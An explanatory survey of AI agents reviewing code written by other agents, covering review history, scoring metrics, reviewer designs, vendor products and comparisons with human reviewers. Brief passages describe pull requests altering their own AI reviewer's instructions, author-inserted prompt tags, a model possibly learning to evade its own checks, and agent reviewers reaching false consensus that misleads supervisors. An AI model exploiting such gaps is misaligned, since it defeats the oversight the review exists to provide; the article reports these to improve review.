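# AI agents reviewing other agents' code and designs: errors found, costs and comparison with human review

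## Code review, coding agents and how a reviewer is scored

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before it joins the shared code. The reviewer has usually been a colleague, but increasingly it is a coding agent, a language model that uses tools to read, write and run code over many steps. Often another coding agent wrote the change, so software can go from request to release with one model writing the code, another reviewing it, and a person loosely supervising. Whether an agent can replace a human reviewer depends on how many faults it catches, how much good code it wrongly flags, and how much it costs compared with a person's time.

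### One small change, from draft to merge

Suppose an online shop decides to waive the shipping fee for any customer who pays 50 euros or more. A developer adds two lines to the function that computes the fee, setting it to zero if the order total is greater than 50. The edit has two bugs. "Greater than" excludes a customer who pays exactly 50 euros. The checkout page, in another file, also passes the function the total before coupons, so someone with 60 euros of goods and a 20-euro coupon pays 40 and still gets free shipping.

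The developer submits the edit as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version of the code after review. The pull request contains a title, a description and the diff, which is the set of lines added, removed or altered. (Engineers at Meta call the whole proposal a diff.) Either the author or a tool picks the reviewers. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers read the diff and comment on particular lines, and the author replies and revises until the reviewers accept the change or somebody closes it. Automated checks run alongside the review. At Google, a change merges once the author and all reviewers are satisfied and no automated analysis blocks it, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024).

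In the shop example, a colleague points out the "greater than", the developer changes it to "at least", and the colleague approves the change, which is then merged. Unless the colleague happens to know how the checkout page works, the merged code still contains the coupon bug. The coupon bug is then an escaped bug, which is a fault that passes review and is discovered after the merge.

When the reviewer is an agent, the first step is handled by the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a working loop. The test set-up in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a fair example. The agent receives an isolated copy of the repository with the change applied, plus the title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It explores, then lists its findings in order of severity. It can search for every place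 that calls the shipping function, open the checkout file and run the code on a 50-euro order. Mostly it will just read, though. Claude Opus 5, the best model in those tests (July 2026), executed code in 9.7% of its turns. Reviewing code without running it is called static review. An agent that gets only the diff can still catch the "greater than" bug, but it cannot see the coupon bug.

A person may read the reviewer's findings and decide what to do, as with a colleague's comments, or the findings may go straight back to the writer, the agent that produced the work, which edits the code and resubmits it. Some teams add a critic, an agent that judges the reviewer's report before anyone acts on it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) used a pipeline of four review agents and a fifth that applied all their comments in one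 pass. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's system reviews and merges some low-risk changes with no human reader, provided they pass a series of automatic gates.

### From inspection meetings to comments in a browser

Formal review began as a meeting. In 1976 Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the procedure IBM had been using. Four people took part: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. After an overview, each studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them paraphrased the logic aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. The meeting was only for finding errors, not for working out solutions. Sessions stopped at two hours because people found errors more slowly after that.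 The author then fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

For systems software, the whole process took the four of them a combined 90 to 100 hours or so. Fagan justified the time by arguing that an error costs 10 to 100 times less to fix early than late. In one program at the insurer Aetna, the inspections caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months into use.

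The weak point of inspections was getting four people into a room. Tools gradually replaced the meeting by circulating code and comments, beginning with ICICLE, which offered inspections over a network in 1990. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird defined the modern practice as informal, tool-based and regular. They watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

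Programmers gave six main reasons for reviewing code. Finding defects was the most common first motive, at 44%, followed by code improvement at 39%. Code improvement covers readability, consistency and the removal of dead code, which is roughly what engineers mean by maintainability. The next four reasons were alternative solutions, knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code. Managers linked team awareness to transparency, meaning that nobody should be able to slip in a change unseen. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) summarizes 2018 interviews in which Google developers gave similar reasons, including education, maintaining norms, gatekeeping and accident prevention.

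The comments did not match the motives. Only 14% concerned defects, against 29% for code improvement, and most of the defects were small logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird attributed the gap to the difficulty of understanding the code. Reviewers who did not know the surrounding code struggled to see why a change existed, let alone what it might break, and 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer. The study covers one company in 2012 and 2013, and counting comments misses anything reviewers learned but did not write down. Still, the findings complicate any comparison with agents. Human review was never very dependable at catching bugs, so matching it on bugs is a lower bar than it sounds. A good part of its value also came from what colleagues learned about each other's code, which an agent's list of findings does not supply by itself.

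The purpose of code review that people now argue about most is accountability. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, the volunteer-run operating system project, and OWASP, a security foundation, require a human to review every pull request, citing security and the need for human responsibility. The software company StrongDM gives its agents the opposite rule: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Better bug-finding scores would not settle this disagreement, because the side that requires human review also wants a person to be responsible for the change.

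### Why the question became pressing

Agents produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so the changes may be smaller at other firms.

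Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, significant lines per human-landed change rose by 105.9% in one year and changes per developer rose by 51%, with agents responsible for more than four-fifths of that growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI repositories have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. This ratio is a rough proxy for attention, because large but simple changes also lower it.

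The idea of using a model as a critic predates these backlogs and comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two agents point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge, expecting that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise answers, including their own, to help people notice flaws they had missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, where the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Most of this work assumes that a person reads the criticism, which may matter, because in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but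 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but brought weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings.

### How to score a reviewer

To score a reviewer, experimenters need changes whose bugs are already known, either because people have confirmed them or because the experimenters planted them. In a hypothetical test of 20 changes, four contain one known bug each and the other sixteen are correct. The reviewer ranks its findings on each change by severity and rejects any change on which it has a finding.

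| Change | Truth | What the reviewer reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buggy | 1 finding, which is the bug | reject |
| 2 | buggy | 3 findings, the bug ranked third | reject |
| 3 | buggy | 6 findings, the bug ranked sixth | reject |
| 4 | buggy | nothing | accept |
| 5 and 6 | correct | 1 mistaken finding on each | reject |
| 7 to 20 | correct | nothing | accept |

**Recall** is the share of known bugs that the reviewer reports. Here it is 3 of 4, or 75%.

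**Recall@k** counts a bug only if it appears among the reviewer's top k findings for that change. Recall@5 is 2 of 4, or 50%, because the bug in change 3 ranks sixth. Recall@1 is 25%. Yang and colleagues vary k to represent limits on a developer's attention. For a team that never reads past the fifth comment, recall@5 is the relevant figure rather than the higher one.

**Precision** is the share of the reviewer's reports that are correct. The reviewer made 12 reports and 3 were correct, so its precision is 25%. Precision can also be calculated from verdicts. The same reviewer rejected five changes and was right about three, which gives 60%. Precision figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

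**F1** folds precision and recall into a single score that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This reviewer's F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1.00, or 0.375. A reviewer that reports only the bug in change 1 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, for an F1 of 0.40. The two scores are nearly the same, though almost any team would prefer one reviewer to the other.

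A **false rejection** is a verdict that correct code is faulty. The reviewer falsely rejects two of the sixteen correct changes (changes 5 and 6), a rate of 12.5%.

A **reviewer-caused failure** is code that worked before the review and fails after it. Suppose the writer follows the review and edits changes 5 and 6, which were already correct. Change 5 still works but change 6 breaks, so one of the sixteen correct changes now fails, a rate of 6.25%. If the writer also fixes the three bugs that the reviewer found, the team merges two faulty changes (4 and 6) instead of the four it would have merged without review. That cuts faulty changes by half, which is less than a recall of 75% suggests.

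Accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer. The reviewer gave the right verdict on 17 of 20 changes, or 85%, but accepting every change would have scored 80%. Precision also depends on the share of changes that are buggy. If the same reviewer, with the same recall and false-rejection rate, checked 1,000 changes of which only ten were buggy, it would rightly reject seven or eight and wrongly reject about 124, so only around 6% of its rejections would be correct. A test set with a high share of buggy changes therefore makes a reviewer's rejections look more reliable than they would be in a code base with few bugs.

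How far to trade recall for precision depends on what a finding is worth. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who trained OpenAI's code reviewer, wanted it to make only comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The invented reviewer has a precision of 25%. If checking a finding takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and a real bug caught saves four hours of later work, the average finding saves 60 − 10 − 15 = 35 minutes. If the findings are style remarks that save only 20 minutes each when correct, the average is 5 − 10 − 15 = −20, a loss of 20 minutes per finding. OpenAI's team accepted somewhat lower recall for this reason, because it believed developers bypass a noisy tool.

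All of these scores depend on the answer key. Many tests have used the comments that human reviewers left on the original pull request and marked an agent down for raising anything else. Yang and colleagues object that these comments include nitpicks that developers accepted out of politeness and miss valid points an agent may raise. Yang and colleagues instead used bugs that developers later fixed, some before the merge and some after it. This measures recall more reliably, but it still cannot show whether an unmatched finding is wrong. If one of the nine reports counted as mistaken in the example were a real bug that nobody had recorded, the reviewer's precision would be 33% instead of 25%.

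## How one agent is set up to review another

How well a reviewer scores depends on the arrangement around it as well as on the model. A model can review code in the conversation in which it wrote that code, or in a new one that contains nothing but the diff. Its verdict may be a comment that the developer is free to ignore, or it may stop the merge. Anyone who sets up an agent review has to settle nine questions:

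| Question | Usual answers |
|---|---|
| Which model reviews? | the writer's own model, or a different one |
| In which session? | the writer's conversation, or a fresh session |
| What does the reviewer see? | the diff, the request, the writer's explanation, the whole repository |
| Can it run code? | no (static review), or yes |
| What can it do? | comment, edit the code, approve, block the merge |
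| How many reviewers? | one, several identical ones, several specialists |
| Do they communicate? | no, through a coordinator, or directly |
| When does the loop stop? | after one pass, after a fixed number of rounds, on approval |
| Where does a person decide? | on every change, only on disputes, or nowhere |

Published designs tend to differ on several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which choice produced a result.

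### The same model in a fresh session

Often the same model writes and reviews the code. OpenAI uses one model for both, with different tasks, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The concern is that the reviewer will share the writer's blind spots. In the team's tests on known issues from OpenAI's code base, GPT-5.1-Codex (December 2025) consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Shared blind spots could explain the gap, but Codex's mistakes could also be harder to find. The team acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure whether a model learns to evade its own checks.

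The simplest way to separate the reviewer from the writer is to run the review in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested how much this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts (Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|
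| the artifact alone, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| the whole conversation that produced the artifact | 27.1% |
| the artifact and the original prompt, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| the whole conversation plus its own first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant (p = 0.004), and those two conditions also differed in the language of the review. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that its advantages over the other two came from the first of three runs, and excluded one run whose records could not be verified. So there is a decent reason not to ask the same session for a second review, but no proof yet that a fresh session beats a single self-review.

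### What the reviewer sees

Giving the reviewer only the diff is fastest, but GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when Trębacz and colleagues also gave it the whole repository and let it run code.

The writer's explanation can help or mislead a reviewer. Yang and colleagues found reviewers that trusted misleading pull request descriptions and code comments. But a reviewer that hasn't seen the request cannot tell, for example, that an order of exactly 50 euros was supposed to ship free. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) give the reviewer the original request word for word but leave out the writer's reasoning, which seems a sensible compromise.

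Reviewers also need information that isn't in the code. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a one-line cleanup that renames an internal notification. The change compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. Teams can put a rule about this in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for agents. In OpenAI's tests, reviewers with such rules made 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them. The required findings were violations of those rules, so the result mostly shows that the reviewer follows written instructions and is little evidence of how well it finds ordinary bugs.

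Text that steers the reviewer can also be used to mislead it. GitHub's Copilot reviewer reads its custom instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to them before merging. A pull request can therefore change the instructions its own reviewer follows. The network company Cloudflare removes certain tags from descriptions and comments before its reviewers see them, because authors could use the tags to insert their own instructions into the prompt.

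### From self-refinement to a panel

Qiu and Gill built their protocol from simpler ones, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. In self-refinement, the agent that wrote the code lists the bugs in it and then rewrites it. With a single reviewer, a separate model call reads the request and the code, cites the lines it objects to and ends with APPROVE or NEEDS_CHANGES. The writing agent then edits the code once. With independent reviewers, two such calls run without seeing each other's output, and the writing agent revises the code using their combined findings.

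Pooling reviewers' findings raises recall only if the reviewers miss different bugs. Two reviewers that each catch half the bugs will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. False findings also accumulate unless they are filtered out. On a set of real pull requests, Qiu and Gill's pair of identical reviewers scored an F1 of 0.503, barely above the 0.495 of a single reviewer.

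Yang and colleagues found that multi-agent set-ups improved bug detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore further improved it by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Vendors are still adding reviewers. GitHub announced on 30 November that it had rebuilt Copilot code review to combine independent AI reviewers, aiming to catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms (Releasebot, *GitHub Release Notes*, 2026).

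One way to filter a pool is to put another agent in charge of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, modelled theirs on academic peer review:

1. An author agent answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. Several reviewers, working separately, each return a decision to accept or reject, a confidence score and their reasons. A reviewer that rejects must name the error.
3. A meta-reviewer reads all the reviews, resolves conflicts between them and makes one decision. If it rejects the answer, it sends the author its reasons and some suggestions.
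4. The author revises, and the panel reviews the new answer. The cycle ends when the meta-reviewer accepts or the rounds run out.

The reviewers never address the author, which saves tokens (the units of text that models process) and spares the author contradictory comments. Models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it, so Wang and colleagues calculate it from the probability P that the model assigned to each of the N tokens in its review:

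confidence = exp[(1/N) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_N)]

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. It measures how predictable the wording was to the model, which is at best an indirect sign that the criticism is right.

MARS was first tested on reasoning questions rather than code, using models that are now old. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini got 48.3% right with MARS and 47.5% with a round-table debate, and MARS used less than half as many tokens. Qiu and Gill adapted it to code with three reviewers and at most two rounds. They told the meta-reviewer to weigh evidence instead of counting votes, since a reviewer can be confidently wrong.

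### An orchestrator with specialists

The reviewers in a panel all do the same job. An orchestrator instead divides the work between sub-agents, separate model sessions that it starts for particular tasks. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an orchestrator that the company runs on its own code.

When an engineer submits a change, the software first filters out lock files, minified code and most generated files, then sorts the change by risk. A change of up to ten lines gets the coordinator and one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security-related files, gets the full team of up to seven specialists. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases and compliance with company rules. Each specialist works in its own session, reads the parts of the diff relevant to its specialty and searches the code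 base as needed.

The specialists grade each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator then merges duplicates and drops speculative complaints, checking the source code when a finding is uncertain. Cloudflare uses its strongest models (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 as of April 2026) only for the coordinator.

The system favours approval. A change with only one warning can still be merged. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, the system withdraws any approval it has given, and a critical finding blocks the merge. A human reviewer can override the verdict by commenting "break glass", for instance to ship an urgent fix.

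Cloudflare's engineers found that the most valuable part of a prompt was the list of things not to report. The security reviewer's list includes theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and problems in code the change does not affect. Without such limits, they write, developers got a stream of speculative warnings and would soon learn to ignore them.

### Adversarial Review, step by step

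Reviewers in MARS don't communicate with each other, and Cloudflare's specialists report only to the coordinator. Qiu and Gill instead wanted reviewing agents to challenge each other without the expense of an open debate. Their protocol has a main agent that writes the code or plan under review (the "artifact"), a reviewer and a critic.

1. The main agent writes a version of the artifact and logs what it changed.
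2. The artifact is now frozen. The reviewer reads it and writes a review.
3. A fresh critic, with the same material, checks whether every reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. It ends with AGREE or DISAGREE.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review and the critic judges again. This inner loop ends when the critic agrees, or after five rounds.
5. If the reviewer found no flaws on its first pass and the critic agreed at once, the protocol accepts the artifact and stops.
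6. Otherwise the main agent edits the artifact in line with the agreed review, and the new version goes back to step 2.

The free-shipping request from the previous section can serve as an example. The main agent writes:

```python
def shipping_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

Suppose that both reviewing agents can open the rest of the repository. A run might go like this:

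| Version | Round | Reviewer | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | An order of exactly 50 still pays. The total might be text instead of a number. | DISAGREE. The checkout page already converts the total to a number. It also passes the total before coupons, which the review missed. |
| 1 | 2 | An order of exactly 50 still pays. The checkout page passes the total before coupons. | AGREE |
| 2 | 1 | No flaws. | AGREE |

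Between the second and third rows, the main agent changes `>` to `>=` and makes the checkout page pass the discounted total. Neither agent edits the code until they finish arguing, so the main agent never acts on the mistaken complaint about text. Version 2 passes on the first attempt, and the protocol stops.

The stopping rule in step 5 is strict. If the critic had raised an objection to version 2 and then withdrawn it, the artifact would have gone through another round, even with no flaws left on the list. Qiu and Gill regard any back-and-forth as a sign that the work is not ready. This adds review of code that may already be correct and creates another opportunity to break it.

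Qiu and Gill also published the protocol as a text file of instructions that a coding agent can follow by itself. In that version, the agent can go through seven inner rounds before it refers the matter to the user. For tests on real repositories, they limited the main agent to two cycles on the plan and two on the code, so a run could end without a clean approval. On programming puzzles, the same model solved 87% with the protocol and 77% without review.

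### When the agents agree too easily

The setup did worse when Qiu and Gill scored the reviews directly. They ran the inner loop alone on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real GitHub diffs, and had GPT-5.2 match the agents' comments against those of the human reviewers. The loop scored an F1 of 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer with no critic.

In one of two failures that Qiu and Gill examined closely, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic accepted everything and added a speculative bug. A formatting step then turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The F1 score for that change was 0.250.

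In the other case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic objected, pointing to a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic switched to AGREE. The final review left out the bug and had an F1 of 0.286. MARS, whose reviewers never exchange messages, caught the same bug and scored 0.667.

Qiu and Gill call this **false consensus**. The agents agree without enough evidence because the protocol pushes them towards agreement. This can mislead anyone supervising the process, since two agents that agree look like two independent checks.

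The fix changed only the prompts and kept the same agents and loop. The critic must now choose one of three verdicts, each of which requires a different action from the reviewer.

| Critic's verdict | When the critic uses it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE | every reported bug is real and none is missing | keep every finding unchanged |
| DISAGREE_EVIDENCE | the critic can cite code that contradicts a finding | revise the finding or drop it |
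| DISAGREE_CONCERN | the critic has doubts but no code to cite against the finding | cite code that confirms the bug, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding |

In the shop example, the critic would answer the complaint about text with DISAGREE_EVIDENCE and quote the line that converts the total. If the reviewer had written only that coupons "might" be a problem, the critic could have answered with DISAGREE_CONCERN, and the reviewer would have had to look for proof. But the prompt calls for confirming code from the diff, and the code that confirms the coupon bug is in another file.

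Under the new prompt, the reviewer must also include any bug that the critic reports as missed. That should prevent a repeat of the second failure, but the reviewer would also have to include the critic's speculative bug from the first.

With the new prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, ahead of the single reviewer, the pair of independent reviewers and MARS (0.501). The lead over a single reviewer is only 0.038, and it may well shrink on new diffs because failures on these same 100 diffs guided the new wording. Agreement with human comments is also a flawed measure. The diagnosis seems more solid than the size of the improvement, since a critic that can be talked out of a correct objection adds little. Asking for code instead of opinions is an easy precaution.

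### What current products let the reviewer do

The big vendors' review products comment on pull requests, take instructions from files in the repository and can hand their findings to an agent that fixes them. They differ mainly in how much control they have over whether the code is merged.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes several agents that examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves, and the system removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. The system labels each finding as important, a nit, or a bug that existed before the change. The result always appears on GitHub as neutral, so it cannot block a merge unless a team builds its own gate from the severity counts. According to the launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, larger changes get more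 agents, and approval is "still a human call".

Developers can also run a review locally before submitting a change. That review starts in a sub-agent with its own context, and with the `--fix` option it also edits the code. It does not read REVIEW.md, where a team sets rules for the online reviewer, so the two reviews can apply different standards to the same change.

According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, its reviewer posts only findings in its two highest priority classes, P0 and P1, unless a team's instructions raise the priority of other issues, such as typos in documentation. A developer can reply "@codex fix the P1 issue", and an agent will work on the pull request and push a fix if it has permission. Srikanth describes the product as an additional reviewer and leaves enforcement to tests and required approvals.

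By default, GitHub's Copilot only comments on pull requests, and GitHub notes that Copilot does not see developers' replies to those comments. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, still in preview and off by default, that lets Copilot formally approve a pull request. If a repository requires an approval before merging, Copilot's approval then counts like a colleague's, though any new commit cancels it. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot has also fully reviewed pull requests opened by its own coding agent since August 2026; these previously got a more limited review. GitHub's documentation still advises teams to add a human review.

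Cursor's Bugbot reviews every update to a pull request and reads the existing comments first to avoid repeating them. In February 2026, Cursor was still planning to have Bugbot verify its own findings, according to Kaplan's *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix*.

Some teams already let agents complete a review without a person. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose product contains no hand-written code. Codex reviews its own change, requests further agent reviews, responds to them and repeats until every agent reviewer approves. People may review pull requests but need not, and the agent refers a decision to them only when it needs human judgement. Stopping when the agents agree could make the loop prone to false consensus, but these agents also launch the application, reproduce the bug and record a video of it before and after the fix. Lopopolo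 cautions that the approach depends heavily on tools built for that one repository.

### Training models to criticise code

Most of these set-ups prompt a general model to act as a reviewer. Researchers have also trained models to review, as McAleese and colleagues did in 2024. Since then, this work has moved from helping human readers towards guiding other agents.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) trains one model on two kinds of exercise. In the first, the model judges a proposed solution to a problem and earns a reward if its verdict matches the known answer. In the second, it writes a solution, and the reward depends on test results. The first exercise scores only the verdict, so a model can earn the reward for rejecting a faulty program even if it has misunderstood the fault, which would matter to a developer who has to act on the review.

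*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains the writer and the critic together. The writer produces a group of attempts at a problem, and the software runs them. The critic predicts which ones will pass and adds a short diagnosis. The writer learns from the critic's feedback only when the predictions match the test results, which keeps an unreliable critic from influencing the training. This method requires tests. *Aletheia* (2026) studies how to train models to judge code without running it, for cases where tests are scarce.

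Other critics review the work while the coding agent is still running. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small models to advise larger coding agents every five or ten steps. These critics point out errors, suggest a general direction and warn when the budget is running low, but do not write the solution. They learned from examples by Claude Opus 4.6 and from pairs of better and worse advice, and they raised the share of real GitHub issues that six coding agents resolved. The critic in OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) estimates how likely a run is to succeed instead of giving advice. A low score can stop the run or trigger another attempt before any person sees the code.

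A critic that works well in training may still work poorly as a reviewer in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a training-time checker can be oversensitive, because its false alarms don't waste developers' time, and that it can use extra information about the task. A reviewer in daily use has to infer what the author intended and keep the author's trust. They also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may become overly cautious or develop a mannered style. OpenAI therefore trains its code reviewer as a separate task.

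## Experiments with human reviewers, alone and with AI help

In experiments, a developer reviewing unfamiliar code alone finds about half of the planted bugs. This is a rough standard for judging agents, though the share varies a lot with the kind of bug and the reviewer's instructions. It is less clear whether people review better when given an AI's findings. In one of two experiments published in 2024, AI help made reviews more complete, but in the other, reviewers with AI help found no more of the planted bugs. Both used versions of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

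### How many planted bugs people find

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a code change made up of five short Java files, without telling them that the researchers had planted two bugs. In one, a discount started at membership level 3 instead of level 2, much like the "greater than 50" mistake in the free-shipping example. In the other, a missing `break` statement made the program apply an extra surcharge to parcels for the UK.

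Of the reviewers, 49% found the first bug and 47% found the second. A quarter found both, and 28% found neither. Reviewers who found one bug were no more likely to find the other. Tossing a coin for each bug would have produced a similar split, so the differences between reviewers in this test look more like luck than skill. Years of experience in programming, Java or code review had no significant effect.

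The order of the files affected how many reviewers found the discount bug. When its file came first, 61% found it, and when it came last, 36% did. The difference for the missing `break` was smaller and could be chance. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them believed that the order had made no difference.

Older experiments give similar figures. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers who read the code however they liked found 43% of the defects, and those with a checklist found 35%. The paper also cites an average detection rate of 57% for inspections of code and design documents.

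These figures are well below Fagan's 82% at Aetna, but his figure was a share of the errors that anyone had noticed. The newer experiments count every planted bug that a reviewer misses, even if no user would have run into it. They also test people working alone, so they cannot show how much Fagan's meetings contributed.

### Why reviewers miss bugs

People often miss a fault because they are looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two well-known security flaws in a code change and had 150 people review it, most of whom reviewed code every day. One was an error message that exposed sensitive data. The other was protecting passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

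| Instructions | Found the exposed data | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| review the code | 3% | 21% |
| review the code for security issues | 46% | 61% |

Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers limited it to items relevant to the change. Only 33 people received the plain instructions, so the 3% represents one reviewer, who worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging sensitive data. Others in the group said they had focused on structure or readability, and one assumed that someone else would do a separate security check.

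The size of this effect matters for any comparison between people and agents. An agent prompted to find bugs has an advantage unrelated to its ability over a human reviewer told only "please review this".

Large changes also make bugs harder to find. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli gave 50 developers, nearly all professionals, three changes to an open-source text editor to review. The small change showed 31 lines of new code, and the two large ones showed 233 and 490. The researchers compared results for one type of bug, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order, and found that reviewers caught it more reliably in the small change. Everyone reviewed the small change first, though, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites studies of real pull requests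 that also link larger changes with less effective review.

Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Reviewers with more of it were moderately better at finding bugs that require combining several parts of the code, such as the coupon bug in the shop example. Working memory made almost no difference for other bugs.

General ability and years of experience therefore explain less than one might expect. Knowing about the particular problem seems to help more, as it did for the bank employee. Developers who own a code base have a lot of this knowledge, but the experimenters deliberately chose code that reviewers were unlikely to know. Fregnan and colleagues wrote new code so that nobody would recognise it, and Baum and colleagues chose a project that they expected few participants to know. The finding that reviewers catch about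 half of planted bugs therefore applies to reviewers who are unfamiliar with the code.

### CriticGPT and the paid contractors

In June 2024, OpenAI made the first prominent claim that a model reviewed code better than people. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The model is now outdated, but its training method and the comparison with people are still instructive.

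Most of the training data came from deliberate sabotage:

1. A contractor took a ChatGPT answer containing Python code, edited a subtle bug into it and described the bug as if reporting it in a review.
2. The contractor tried the bug on an existing AI critic. The critic was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts, and if it did not, the contractor looked for a trickier bug.
3. The contractor rated several critiques of the altered code. The ratings covered whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it was complete, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
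4. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the overall ratings, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting bugs gave the raters something definite to check. They agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse.

When CriticGPT reviewed an answer, the software searched over 28 samples and picked the critique with the highest value of:

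score = reward + λ × number of passages criticised

The reward is the reward model's score, and λ sets how strongly the search favours longer critiques. A higher λ produces critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more false ones, so the team could trade precision for recall without retraining the model.

The human reviewers in OpenAI's comparison were contractors from the pool that helped to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then rated the human and AI critiques without knowing their source.

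CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on these bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The second comparison somewhat favoured people because it used only errors that a contractor had already noticed. But preferences also reflect how helpful and well written a critique is, so the 63% is weak evidence of how many bugs either side found.

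The contractors are a fair baseline for OpenAI's purpose, since it was using their judgements to train its models. They are a poor stand-in for a colleague reviewing a pull request, partly because they worked on short pieces of code with no repository around them. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor results mainly to writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. A developer who works with the same libraries every day would have fewer gaps in that knowledge. The team wrote that some people could surely outperform the models.

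CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing problems and raising nitpicks much more often than the contractors did. OpenAI therefore also tested teams, in which a contractor could edit CriticGPT's critique. The teams' critiques were far more complete than those of contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than the contractors' own.

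The contractors got this result mostly by deleting comments from the critic's draft, and they seldom added any. They improved the critic's precision but reported few bugs that it had missed.

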